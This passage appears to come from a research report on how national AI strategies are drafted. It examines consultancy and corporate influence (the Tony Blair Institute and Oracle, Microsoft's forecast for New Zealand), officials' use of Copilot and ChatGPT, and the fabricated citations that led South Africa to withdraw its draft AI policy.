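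On safety, the playbook advises governments to choose binding law, voluntary guidance or a mix of the two, and to build or obtain safety tools. It treats the choice between developing a national model and adapting a foreign one as a matter of competitiveness, so a ministry that followed it closely might never discuss dependence on foreign suppliers as a risk.

The partnership shows that a consultancy helped shape a major donor's general advice, but not that BCG wrote Egypt's strategy or any other country's. The contract in Georgia is a more direct case because it concerned a specific strategy.

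### The Tony Blair Institute and Oracle

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) has more than 900 staff and works in at least 45 countries. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reports that the personal foundation of Oracle founder Larry Ellison has donated or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021. Agência Pública breaks this down into $130 million given from 2021 to 2023 and $218 million pledged since then. TBI's 2023 turnover was $145.3 million.

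Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, which both specialise in investigations, spoke to 29 people who worked at TBI or had done so in the past. Most of them would talk only anonymously. Several outlets published versions of the findings, including *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, all based on the same interviews and documents. More than a dozen of the former employees had advised governments or drawn up recommendations in nine developing countries. Some described promoting Oracle's services, and one said the work felt like "tech sales". A former employee recalled that officials in Kenya had heard the Oracle pitch so often that they joked about "Uncle Larry".

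The Tony Blair Institute's financial reports show that it offered technology-related support to more than four in five of its client countries in 2022, up from one in five in 2020. The increase came after Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, began making large donations to the institute, though the pandemic and the progress of AI could also have caused some of it. The reports don't show that the institute's advice favoured Oracle.

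Two employees also recalled that sections on risks started disappearing from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former TBI data analyst who spoke on the record, said senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about power supply and cybersecurity when TBI recommended new technology to African governments. Leaving out risks matters more for AI strategies than the sales claims do, because a ministry can reject an Oracle contract when it sees the price but may not notice that a report omits a risk.

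TBI denies promoting Oracle. A spokesperson said that the two are separate organisations that work together to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that TBI "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests". TBI says that governments choose their own suppliers and that it takes no part in their procurement. It also says that Ellison is one of many major funders and that donations are set aside for particular purposes.

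Rwanda's experience gives some support to both sides. TBI had worked there for years when the government published a tender in 2021 to replace its Oracle database systems, complaining of very high costs. A TBI client could evidently still decide to leave Oracle. But the case also fits the problem former staff described, in which a country becomes tied to one supplier and finds it expensive to leave.

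The investigators also saw a draft AI policy for Ethiopia that TBI was working on in 2020, when the country was close to civil war. It recommended introducing self-driving cars, partly because Ethiopia's varied terrain would be good for testing them. One author questioned this argument in a comment on the draft. The draft is good evidence of poor advice at that stage, but it doesn't show that the advice survived into the policy Ethiopia adopted four years later.

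None of this establishes what TBI did in Zambia. The published investigation doesn't discuss that country's AI strategy. The strategy calls for national data repositories, an idea too common to trace to TBI. TBI and Ellison have both urged Britain to bring its scattered public data together, but Ghana's strategy also calls for data repositories, and its summary doesn't list TBI among its helpers. Zambia's successive drafts could show whether a section on risks became shorter after TBI joined. The funding is a good reason to ask the ministry for those drafts.

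### What technology companies offer

Companies also deal with governments directly, most visibly through training. In its *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), the Nigerian centre NCAIR counts more than 700,000 people reached by AI and digital skills programmes. Microsoft's programme accounts for 350,000 of them, and Google has launched AI lessons in Hausa and Yoruba.

These programmes give people skills that the government would struggle to pay for, and they introduce future workers to the company's products. Neither effect has much to do with a strategy's content. Training regulators is more delicate. Microsoft and Data Science Nigeria have also run specialised AI governance training for the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which may one day have to investigate Microsoft. The commission's staff may well have learned things about AI systems that only a company could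 teach, but they would still need independent training before deciding whether a company's account of a risk is complete.

Companies also gain influence by investing. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) reports that the African company Cassava Technologies announced plans at a summit in Kigali in April 2025 to invest up to $720 million in computing centres with the American chipmaker Nvidia. The centres would serve Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. A government that expects such a project has a reason to write rules the investors can accept, even if they never comment on a draft.

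Companies also pay for research and economic forecasts. Meta funded a study of AI in Africa by the Global Center on AI Governance, according to the center's records. New Zealand's government cited a Microsoft forecast in its strategy. Funding doesn't make a study wrong, but a company that sells AI is more likely to commission an estimate of AI's benefits than of the cost of depending on its products.

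Officials often quote forecasts without saying where they come from. A senior Zambian official said that AI might add up to 8% to the country's GDP by 2030 (Mulenga, 2025, *AI contribution to Zambia's GDP expected to rise*). In June 2026 the same official cited African Development Bank studies, which project that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. Munga and Quansah estimate $2.9 to $4.8 billion by 2030. The $1 trillion figure is more than 200 times the top of their range. Five extra years can't explain that difference, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong or measure something else.

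### Why ministries accept the help

Zambia's timetable shows one practical reason governments use outside advisers. In early July 2024, Mutati had about sixteen weeks until the anniversary on which he had promised to launch the strategy. His ministry had to hold consultations, check the text against three international frameworks and plan two years of work, in a country short of AI specialists. Hiring enough staff would probably have taken longer than writing the strategy. Outside advisers were available immediately and had seen how other governments handled the same job.

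Officials also expect to learn from working with outsiders. In November 2025, Mutati said of Finland that "they are helping us build capability, policy frameworks and institutional confidence" (Khoza, 2025, *Zambia taps Finland to speed up national AI strategy*). If he is right, the ministry should need less help with its next strategy, which it has to start preparing now. A strategy that donors recognise can also attract money. The Global Center praises Zambia and Kenya for bringing in international expertise and following established ethical guidelines, which it says makes later partnerships easier. It also asks whose priorities are guiding Africa's future in AI.

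Munga and Quansah report that African policymakers at the Kigali summit warned against "copy-pasting" and wanted partnerships that would not limit their governments' options. Nigerian officials described their diaspora as a vital source of knowledge for their strategy. The diaspora is a good alternative to foreign consultants for Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people and researchers at universities around the world. But Zambia has about a tenth of Nigeria's population and far fewer specialists abroad to consult.

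## Where did each part of New Zealand's strategy come from?

New Zealand's government wrote its AI strategy without contractors or consultants, but much of the content came from outside. The drafts follow the OECD's outline, the main economic forecast comes from Microsoft, and officials used a language model for some of the work. These parts can be traced because Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, requested the drafts under the country's freedom-of-information law.

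The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published the final version of *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* on 8 July 2025. Lensen requested and received two earlier drafts with the same main title, one from April and one from May. MBIE calls them the two most widely shared drafts, so there were probably others.

### What Cabinet had already decided

The oldest part of the strategy comes from a series of Cabinet decisions. In July 2023, ministers in the previous government noted that both the opportunities and the risks of AI deserved more policy work, according to New Zealand Cabinet's *Additional Item* (2023). In June 2024 Judith Collins, the new government's technology minister, took a paper, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to a Cabinet committee. New Zealand Cabinet's *Going for Growth* (2025), the minute of a later meeting, records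 that the committee promoted the OECD AI Principles as a "key direction".

The NZ Herald reported that Collins's paper promised a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach". The paper also said that businesses were slow to adopt AI partly because they didn't know what the rules would be. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MBIE Cabinet paper on the approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* lists general mistrust of AI among the obstacles in the paper. So a year before the strategy came out, the government had already decided to rely mainly on existing laws and was treating mistrust as something that held the economy back.

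The AI Forum (2025), an industry body funded by its members, says it published an AI Blueprint for the country in July 2024. Both drafts describe the strategy as building on that blueprint. The final text praises the forum but does not mention the blueprint.

### From the OECD's outline to a list of barriers

In the drafts, each of the five main chapters takes up one of the OECD's five recommendations to governments. MBIE changed the order and gave some of the chapters local names, such as "Building Kiwi capacity". A label next to the third chapter still reads "2. Enabling ecosystem", which is that topic's number on the OECD's list. Most of the content is local, including rural broadband, a research tax credit and an AI system that predicts when tourists will see whales. Officials seem to have used the OECD's headings mainly to sort programmes the government was already running.

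The May draft adds four measures of success to the April draft. Three are domestic: tax credits for AI research, business use of AI, and enrolment in relevant courses. The fourth is a higher ranking in the Oxford Insights readiness index. Government agencies had asked for success indicators in their feedback, which may be why MBIE added them.

Ministers cared about the rankings too. In *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the June 2025 paper asking Cabinet to approve the strategy, the minister complained that New Zealand ranked 40th of 188 countries in the Oxford Insights index and 35th of 36 in a Stanford one. The minister noted that many such indices check whether a country has a strategy, and called a public position on AI important "for the purposes of overseas rankings" and for attracting foreign capital. This is better evidence that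 governments write strategies to improve their rankings than Levy Yeyati's examples from Latin America, because here a minister gave the rankings as a reason to publish. But the minister asked for no new money, so there is no sign that pursuing a higher ranking took funds from anything else.

MBIE had organised the drafts around the OECD Principles, but the final text has a different structure and no success indicators. MBIE now argues that New Zealand should become a sophisticated adopter of AI models built elsewhere, and that the government should remove the barriers that stop businesses from using them. It names four: regulatory uncertainty, "perceived complexity, ethics, and risk", a lack of understanding and perceived value, and a lack of skills. The Principles now appear in a table under the first barrier, where MBIE uses them to support its case against new laws and assures readers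 that adopting them requires no regulation beyond existing law.

The restructuring came late. The paper that went to Cabinet on 30 June still said the strategy was framed around the five OECD recommendations, and its appendix has nearly the same title as the drafts. Eight days later the new technology minister, Shane Reti, published a text with a different subtitle and chapters. Cabinet had authorised him to make "further, minor amendments". The government released the paper without the attached strategy, so it is unclear whether MBIE rewrote the text just before the meeting or after it.

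Cabinet had also agreed that the strategy would promise rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD", but the published text does not include this promise. It would have tied New Zealand's AI rules to those of similar countries.

### The NZ$76 billion forecast

In his foreword, Reti writes that generative AI alone could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, or over 15% of GDP. The same figure comes first in the official one-page summary, MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The figure is from Microsoft and Accenture's *New Zealand's Generative AI Opportunity* (2024). Accenture, a consultancy, did the modelling. Microsoft's *Generative AI* describes the report as commissioned for Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot.

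Accenture started with 19,000 tasks from 400 occupations. Human reviewers and a machine-learning program judged how much generative AI could help with each one. According to the presentation by Microsoft and Accenture (2024), it could help with 38% of working hours, assisting the worker in 24% and automating the other 14%. Accenture then estimated that the average worker would save 275 hours a year, and assumed that workers would spend this time on other productive work. From this, it projected a 15.5% rise in productivity by 2038.

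Accenture said in a statement published by the news site Scoop that, for a parallel forecast for the Asia-Pacific region, it also built scenarios that varied the speed of adoption, the focus on innovation and the number of workers displaced. It then compared GDP in each scenario with a baseline.

A rough check shows how much depends on the saved time. A full-time worker in New Zealand works about 1,800 hours a year after holidays, so the share saved is:

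275 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 15%

That is almost the same as the forecast increase in GDP. If workers turned only half the saved hours into extra output, the gain on this simple arithmetic would be about NZ$38 billion. In Microsoft's own example from the time, staff at the power company Genesis Energy reported that Copilot saved them about an hour a week, which is also much less than 275 hours a year. But Accenture based its Asia-Pacific time savings on what generative AI could do in 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since then. If it did the same for New Zealand, the forecast could just as easily be too low.

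The number also changed as people repeated it. Microsoft's *Generative AI expected to more than double New Zealand’s productivity* (2024) gives an expected gain of NZ$76 billion a year and a best case of NZ$102 billion a year. The Cabinet paper gives "up to $75 billion", which turns the expected gain into a maximum. Microsoft's New Zealand head later gave the range as NZ$76 to 108 billion (Sorenson, in *Unlocking New Zealand’s $3.4 billion AI advantage*). The strategy doesn't mention that the figure is annual.

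Microsoft's forecast came with a warning that New Zealand would miss out on at least NZ$33 billion without more focus on policy, skills and trust in AI. Accenture's forecast for Ireland has a similar form, with a possible gain of €148 billion by 2038 and up to €96 billion of it at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Generative artificial intelligence could be worth €148bn to Republic's economy by 2038* (2024). Microsoft also has an American version, *The $3.8 trillion opportunity*. Like the OECD's list of recommendations, this kind of forecast is a template reused in different countries.

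The drafts cite the Microsoft figure alongside several others. Accenture forecasts US$4.5 trillion for the Asia-Pacific and McKinsey forecasts US$2.6 to 4.4 trillion a year for the world, but neither gives a separate figure for New Zealand. The only other local numerical estimate comes from the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research and the telecoms company Spark, which found that a 20% increase in the use of advanced digital technologies could grow GDP by 1.15% to 2.08% "per annum".

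The drafts don't explain what "per annum" means. If it means GDP would be that much higher in any given year, the gain is at most about a seventh of Microsoft's 15%. If it means the economy would grow that much faster every year, the gain compounds to between 17% and 33% after 14 years, which is more than Microsoft's. The estimate also covers technologies other than AI. The drafts also refer to Treasury analysis but give no figure from it. By July, only Microsoft's forecast was left.

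Four of the eight entries in the final reference list come from technology companies: Datacom, Google, Microsoft and Spark. The two drafts were no more independent of the industry. Both contain a box on how AI helps firms, with two figures from Microsoft, one from Amazon's cloud business and one from the AI Forum. The AI Forum figure probably comes from Callaghan Innovation's *AI in Action* (2024), which Amazon's cloud business sponsored. MBIE cut the box from the final version.

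The text also never cites the Google entry in the reference list. MBIE cites the cluster analysis by Denford and colleagues for the claim that countries with clear, supportive AI policies "consistently outperform" those with fragmented or restrictive ones, but that study sorted strategies by their contents, which can't show how well any country performed. The claim isn't in either draft, so someone added it after staff had started using Copilot.

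### What Copilot could have contributed

MBIE (2025) told Lensen in a letter that most of the drafting took place between February and June 2025, and that the staff involved received Microsoft Copilot licences around May. The ministry encouraged them to use it to compare documents, generate ideas and images, summarise, rewrite passages and clarify citations. How they used it is less clear. The inside cover of the strategy mentions only some "content ideation", while the foreword describes the whole document as written "with the assistance of AI". According to a case study, officials also used AI to review literature and improve readability.

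MBIE was more precise about how it had used AI on another document, a draft fuel security plan. It said staff had used AI only to refine the language, with prompts such as "make clearer", and had accepted few of the suggestions.

Dates can narrow down what Copilot might have added to the AI strategy:

| Part of the strategy | Earliest known version | May draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for existing laws | Cabinet paper, June 2024 | Yes | Yes |
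| Mistrust as an obstacle | Cabinet paper, June 2024 | In passing | Prominent |
| OECD recommendations as the outline | April draft | Yes | No, only listed |
| NZ$76 billion forecast | April draft | Yes | Yes |
| Māori data and cultural property | April draft | Yes | Yes, rewritten |
| Oxford Insights rank as a measure of success | May draft | Yes | No |
| Adopting foreign models instead of building them | Final text | No | Yes |
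| Ethics and risk as a barrier to uptake | Final text | No | Yes |

The first five parts predate the Copilot licences, so Copilot could have influenced them only if someone on the team had early access. MBIE's *Use of artificial intelligence relating to the South Island portfolio* describes a small trial that the ministry ran while scoping the strategy, which may have provided that access. It is harder to tell whether Copilot influenced the May draft. Its cover has the heading "Note on AI use" with nothing under it, so the drafters already expected to disclose something.

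The last two parts appeared when Copilot was available, and experiments have found that writing assistants can shift the opinions people express. But both parts also follow easily from the 2024 Cabinet paper, which raised concerns about slow uptake and mistrust of AI. Reti himself thought New Zealand couldn't be expected to build its own models, according to *Govt’s ‘light touch’ AI strategy aims to boost private investment* (Mace, 2025). Only the prompts could show who suggested what, and the ministry has released none from the drafting.

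The prompts MBIE did release date from 20 August 2025, six weeks after the strategy was published. Lensen had asked how consultation had changed the strategy. MBIE replied that reviewing all the correspondence would be too much work and sent him a summary of the feedback. When he asked how staff had produced the summary, Rae (2025), a manager at the ministry, confirmed that they had used Copilot and checked the results against the raw data. In the transcripts, an official asks for a high-level summary with agency names removed (MBIE, 2025).

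This use of Copilot came too late to affect the strategy, but it affected what the public could learn about objections to the strategy. For example, the summary of agency feedback includes a recommendation for a coordinated approach to preventing harm from AI (MBIE, 2025), but readers can't tell which agency made it or how strongly.

### Risk in the drafts and the final text

Both drafts treat AI partly as a security problem. They warn that hostile states, criminals and terrorists could exploit it, and they commit intelligence agencies to watching for new threats. They also mention the international AI safety summits as a place to shape global norms. New Zealand had signed a statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024 and joined the earlier Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, according to Scoop's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

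None of this is in the final text. Privacy, security, bias and human oversight of critical decisions now appear mainly as concerns that make businesses hesitate, and the government's response is voluntary guidance. In the section on the next barrier, MBIE says that media coverage of "dystopian scenarios" and misuse adds to businesses' uncertainty. The ministry still promises to update laws when new risks arise. No version discusses losing control of an advanced AI system.

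Dependence on foreign suppliers also gets less attention in the final text. The drafts argued that data centres in New Zealand give the country more control over its data. The May draft also listed privileged access to advanced chips under an American export rule, which the US government announced that month it was scrapping. The final text omits both points, and on dependence it includes only a hope that international collaboration will build skills at home "rather than creating dependency".

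The Cabinet paper includes an objection from the Privacy Commissioner, who supported wider use of AI but thought the strategy missed the chance to consider the risks fully. The commissioner cited a survey of 47 countries in which New Zealanders were the least likely to have a high acceptance of AI. Four in five considered current regulation inadequate. The commissioner and MBIE agreed that mistrust slows adoption and that the country didn't need a separate AI law yet. But MBIE offered businesses reassurance and guidance, while the commissioner wanted the government to find the gaps in existing safeguards and start by updating the Privacy Act.

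Lensen went further and called for new legislation with well-funded enforcement. In *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025), he told RNZ that the strategy was "worryingly light" on ethical and social issues, and warned that health systems bought from overseas might not suit New Zealand's population. The head of the Council of Trade Unions worried about clerical jobs and AI surveillance at work. Simon Bridges of the Auckland Business Chamber welcomed the strategy because many small firms didn't know where to start.

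Reti said the strategy would help build public trust, or "social licence", and attract investment, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches its first national AI strategy* (2025). Mace (2025), in *Govt's AI 'strategy' is nothing of the sort, says tech sector*, reports complaints from some in the technology industry that the strategy lacked measurable goals, which the May draft had contained.

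### Māori data

Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about their people, language and culture, is the clearest local concern in the strategy and was there before the Copilot licences. Under the heading of opportunities for the Māori economy, the April draft describes Māori knowledge and data as *taonga* (treasures) and warns that AI can misappropriate them, including when developers use them to train models. Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development, was to work on removing regulatory barriers to selling cultural intellectual property and to make sure the benefits flowed back to Māori.

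The passage appears in the final text as a case study in the chapter on barriers. It describes the danger more directly, with a specific objection to training AI models on cultural knowledge without consent, but the commitment is weaker because Te Puni Kōkiri is now "exploring ways" to prevent misappropriation. The final text also omits the promise about benefits and the drafts' table of actions, which had scheduled a policy on cultural property in AI for completion by 2026.

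In their feedback, people outside government had asked for a Māori AI governance board and more attention to obligations under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. The final text doesn't include such a board or mention the treaty.

Karaitiana Taiuru, who chairs the AI Forum's Māori advisory panel, still thought the strategy and its accompanying guidance gave Māori "fair and representative consideration". He told the Science Media Centre that their many references to Māori data and culture amounted to the treaty's principles, even without a heading for it. In slides from the same month, though, Taiuru (2025) noted that the strategy mentions neither the treaty nor the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Waatea News (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was warning of serious risks if national AI policy left out Indigenous perspectives.

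In October 2025, a group working for Māori tribal leaders published its own framework for protecting Māori data and urged government agencies to build it into their policies, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025). In July 2026, the Ministry for Regulation confirmed in *Official information request* (2026) that nobody with specific Māori expertise had helped to develop or review its AI guidance for regulators, which instead refers readers to other sources on Māori data.

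## What happens when language models help to write AI policy?

New Zealand's officials disclosed that they had used Copilot on their AI strategy but did not say what it had contributed. In South Africa, journalists found signs of a language model in the draft AI policy, and a month later the government admitted that officials had used ChatGPT.

A model can put false statements or invented sources into a policy. It can also make the wording more like that of other documents, or change which problems the government puts first. False statements and invented sources are the easiest of these to prove and correct. A change in priorities would matter more, but it leaves no evidence as obvious as a citation to a journal article that doesn't exist.

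### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's Cabinet approved the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The draft, from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, has 86 pages and lists 67 references. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. At about the same time, News24 reported that at least six of the references were fictitious.

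The fake citations in South Africa's draft AI policy were hard to spot because the journals exist. The draft cites one article each from *AI & Society*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. Editors of all three told News24 that they had never published the articles, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. A typical citation, for "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa", gives volume, issue and page numbers.

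Of the 67 references, 28 are comments that companies, public bodies and individuals submitted on an earlier government document, although The Next Web describes all 67 as academic. The six known fakes are about 15% of the 39 references that drafters had to find for themselves, compared with 9% of the whole list. There may be more fakes. Daily Maverick (2026) gives a 2024 article by "Müller Schmidt" as another example, but it isn't in the published reference list.

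Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* reports that the department then suspended two officials and blamed "irresponsible use of AI tools". Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A Government Gazette notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal formal, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

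### What officials have said about the error

Malatsi and his senior officials explained themselves to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. They had not disclosed this while the department was working on the draft.

She traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. The committee's chair asked whether fictitious references in that document had ended up in South Africa's policy. Jordan-Dyani replied that this was part of the investigation, Joburg ETC reports.

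The Chilean document can't be the whole explanation, because all three articles that the editors disowned have South Africa in their titles, and a Chilean author would have had little reason to cite them. ChatGPT may have adapted Chilean references to suit a South African text, or produced new ones when an official asked it for supporting sources. Either explanation would fit both parts of Jordan-Dyani's account, but the department would have to release the Chilean document and the prompts to show which is right.

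The checks failed as well. According to ITWeb, Malatsi told the committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". In September he was still defending his review of the content. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that he called his office's feedback "very, very robust" from the first draft. Days later, Whitehead (2026) quoted him in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* on what the review had missed.

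Reviewers can discuss a policy's substance thoroughly without opening its bibliography, but this draft also had mistakes in the main text. Its timetable has the government finalising the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the draft came out. The proposed regulator is an "AI Regulatory Authority" in one section and an "AI Regulatory Council" in the next, on the same page. These mistakes suggest that nobody read the final version closely from beginning to end, though neither suggests that a language model wrote it.

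Some MPs feared that the two officials would become scapegoats for a failure that several layers of approval had missed. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He and Jordan-Dyani said that using AI was not misconduct in itself. The department now plans to require disclosure and to check documents even when nobody has declared using AI.

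### Did the policy's ideas come from a model?

The invented citations in South Africa's AI policy show that someone used a language model, but not how much of the text came from it. An official could have written every proposal and asked ChatGPT only for the bibliography. The citations therefore don't establish the claim in The Next Web's headline that South Africa used AI to write the policy.

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs suspended two officials over invented references in a white paper. The department found that the body of the paper never cited them, and concluded that someone had probably generated the list with AI and attached it afterwards, according to The Citizen's *Two Home Affairs officials suspended after AI ‘hallucinations’ found in policy paper*. It hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out.

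The draft AI policy can be compared with a policy framework the government published in 2024. The drafters say they built on that framework and on the 32 submissions it received. The description of the framework here comes from OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026), an entry in the organisation's policy database, and from the law firm ITLawCo. The list of the draft's six pillars comes from another law firm, Deneys.

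| | 2024 framework | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Method of analysis | The "Futures Triangle": pressures of the present, aims for the future, obstacles from the past | The same |
| Structure | Twelve pillars | Six pillars; at least one old pillar, on AI in the public sector, survives as a "building block" |
| Growth and jobs | A general aim | A pillar of its own |
| Culture | A pillar on cultural and human values | A pillar on preserving culture and working with other countries |
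| Human control | A pillar of its own | Part of a pillar on human-centred use |
| New public bodies | None in either summary | Seven, including an ethics board, an ombudsperson and a safety institute |

Many of the ideas in the draft therefore predate whatever editing the two officials did with ChatGPT. Other parts have visible foreign sources. The draft quotes a long passage from the OECD Principles, with a reference, and Daily Maverick describes the draft's risk tiers as loosely modelled on the EU AI Act. ChatGPT could have suggested either source, but officials in many countries use both without help from a language model.

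However, ChatGPT had been available for well over a year when the government wrote the framework, so the framework isn't proof of human authorship. The origins of the seven new bodies are also harder to trace. One of them, an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, has a local precedent in South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which compensates victims of traffic accidents. The draft also refers to *Batho Pele* ("people first"), the country's principles for public service, and proposes AI translation between all 12 official languages. The drafters therefore probably didn't just accept a generic text, although a model can produce local details when an official asks for them.

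One sentence in the draft addresses dependence by requiring foreign AI providers to meet local standards of accountability, but it is less clear who would enforce this. When the committee asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving area, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't." That government would find it hard to staff seven new bodies, regardless of who proposed them.

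A check for invented articles would miss two other weaknesses in the draft's sourcing. The draft cites two real studies, one of electricity meters and one of Nepal's stock market, for a general description of machine learning. It also says AI will contribute about $19.9 trillion to the global economy by 2030, without citing a source at that point.

### The redraft

Malatsi appointed a panel of seven experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, to review the policy. They are unpaid and advise the department, which still writes the policy. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports that their job includes replacing flawed citations. The panel should also test any claim that rested on a nonexistent article, because finding a real article that agrees with the claim doesn't test it.

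The department first planned to send the new draft to Cabinet in November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By late October the Cabinet date had moved to March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

Parliament has also had trouble following the work. In November, officials rewriting the policy said they had no mandate to brief MPs, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI law at the time. This secrecy makes it harder to find out how much of the old text, or of a model's text, survives in the new text.

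### How often models invent sources

The same problem has occurred outside South Africa. *The AI policy that AI broke* (Ndlovu, 2026) mentions Australian government reports and American court filings, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five cases involving governments. These are only the cases that someone caught, so they can't show how common the problem is.

Academic papers give a better idea of how common invented citations are, because researchers have checked them in bulk. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* that found at least one potentially invented citation in 2.6% of papers published in 2025, up from 0.3% in 2024. It also reports that GPTZero, which makes AI detectors, checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found over 100 invented citations across at least 53 of them (roughly 1.3%).

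These rates are for finished papers, whose authors had a chance to remove mistakes. In another study cited by The Next Web, only 26.5% of the references that several models produced were entirely correct. The rest include real articles with a wrong date or page number, so fewer than 73.5% were invented. A language model working from memory predicts what a reference should look like, but one connected to a search engine can look it up. Officials can also check a list of 67 references in a day or two.

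### A drafting tool for 56 countries

Officials in South Africa used a general chatbot without telling anyone. In August 2024, the Commonwealth Secretariat launched StrategusAI, a tool made to help governments write AI policy, with the American chipmaker Intel. It planned to test the tool in Fiji and Brunei before opening it to all 56 member countries (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2024).

A user picks documents from a shortlist and adds others from their own country. The tool then combines them into a draft suited to that country. This should produce fewer invented facts than asking a chatbot to write without source documents, because officials can compare the draft with the documents they chose. But as with the OECD's toolkit, a narrow choice of examples would make strategies more alike, so whoever compiles the shortlist has a lot of influence.

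Sustainable Living Lab advised on the tool, as did Oxford Insights, the consultancy that publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Policymakers from several Commonwealth countries helped design it, and Rwanda's government championed the project. Oxford Insights was an obvious choice of adviser because it knows many national strategies, but its index also awards points to governments that have a national AI strategy. The tool and the index may therefore reflect the same idea of what a good strategy contains, though this doesn't mean that the advice was self-serving.

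The Secretariat says a single policy or strategy can cost $250,000 to $1.5 million in consulting fees and take six months to a year. Saving even the lower amount would be significant for a small island state. But the launch announcement gives no price for using the tool and no measured savings, because the pilots had not yet taken place.

The announcement doesn't mention any strategy produced with StrategusAI. When Faveri and Bhasin surveyed the world's governments at the end of 2025, sixteen months after the launch, they found that Fiji had no national AI strategy and wasn't preparing one. The pilot may have dealt with some other policy, since the tool isn't limited to AI, but if it was meant to give Fiji an AI strategy within weeks, it didn't succeed.

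In *The AI paradox in Commonwealth nations*, Kakkara and Singh see StrategusAI as a chance for small states to take part in policymaking, but they object that its designers did not follow the International Labour Organization's approach of bringing governments, employers and workers together as equal participants. They also see a conflict of interest in using AI to write rules for AI, because governments may put speed before real engagement with workers and civil society.

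Haste is a fair worry, but Intel's role is closer to a conflict of interest because the company sells chips for AI. A ministry could use the weeks it saves to consult unions, with a concrete draft to show them. But officials would already have chosen the documents that define the problem, so workers would need a say in that choice too.

### Costa Rica's ChatGPT bill

The clearest early case of a language model drafting AI rules is in Costa Rica. In May 2023 a group of deputies introduced Bill 23.771 to regulate AI, and Vanessa Castro, one of its main backers, said publicly that ChatGPT had drafted it. The deputies had asked the model to think like a lawyer with the power to make laws and to write a bill that fitted the country's constitution.

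So the story is true, but a few legislators had only proposed a bill, which is far from a law or a government strategy. The prompt included an instruction to fit the constitution but no evidence about which AI risks mattered most to Costa Ricans, so any priorities in the bill had to come from the model's training or later human changes. The deputies disclosed how they had written the bill, so colleagues and the public could read it with that in mind from the first day, which South Africans could not do in their country's case.

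### Do writing assistants change what people write?

A reader can find invented references by checking a document, but detecting subtler effects takes an experiment that compares people writing with and without a model. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about culturally specific subjects, with or without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions saved the American participants more effort than the Indian participants. They also moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles, so the two groups wrote more alike.

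This is direct evidence that writing became more uniform, and it shows which group's writing changed most. But the participants worked alone on short personal texts, while a national strategy goes through months of meetings. Officials who already write in the standard language of international organisations may also have little local style to lose.

Models' answers also seem to reflect some cultures' values more than others by default. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg, Baker and Kizilcec, 2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models with survey results from 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer of these models to answer as a person from a particular country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries. A ministry can easily add such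 an instruction, although it didn't help everywhere. All five models are now old, and the survey asked about matters such as religion and trust, which are not closely related to AI policy.

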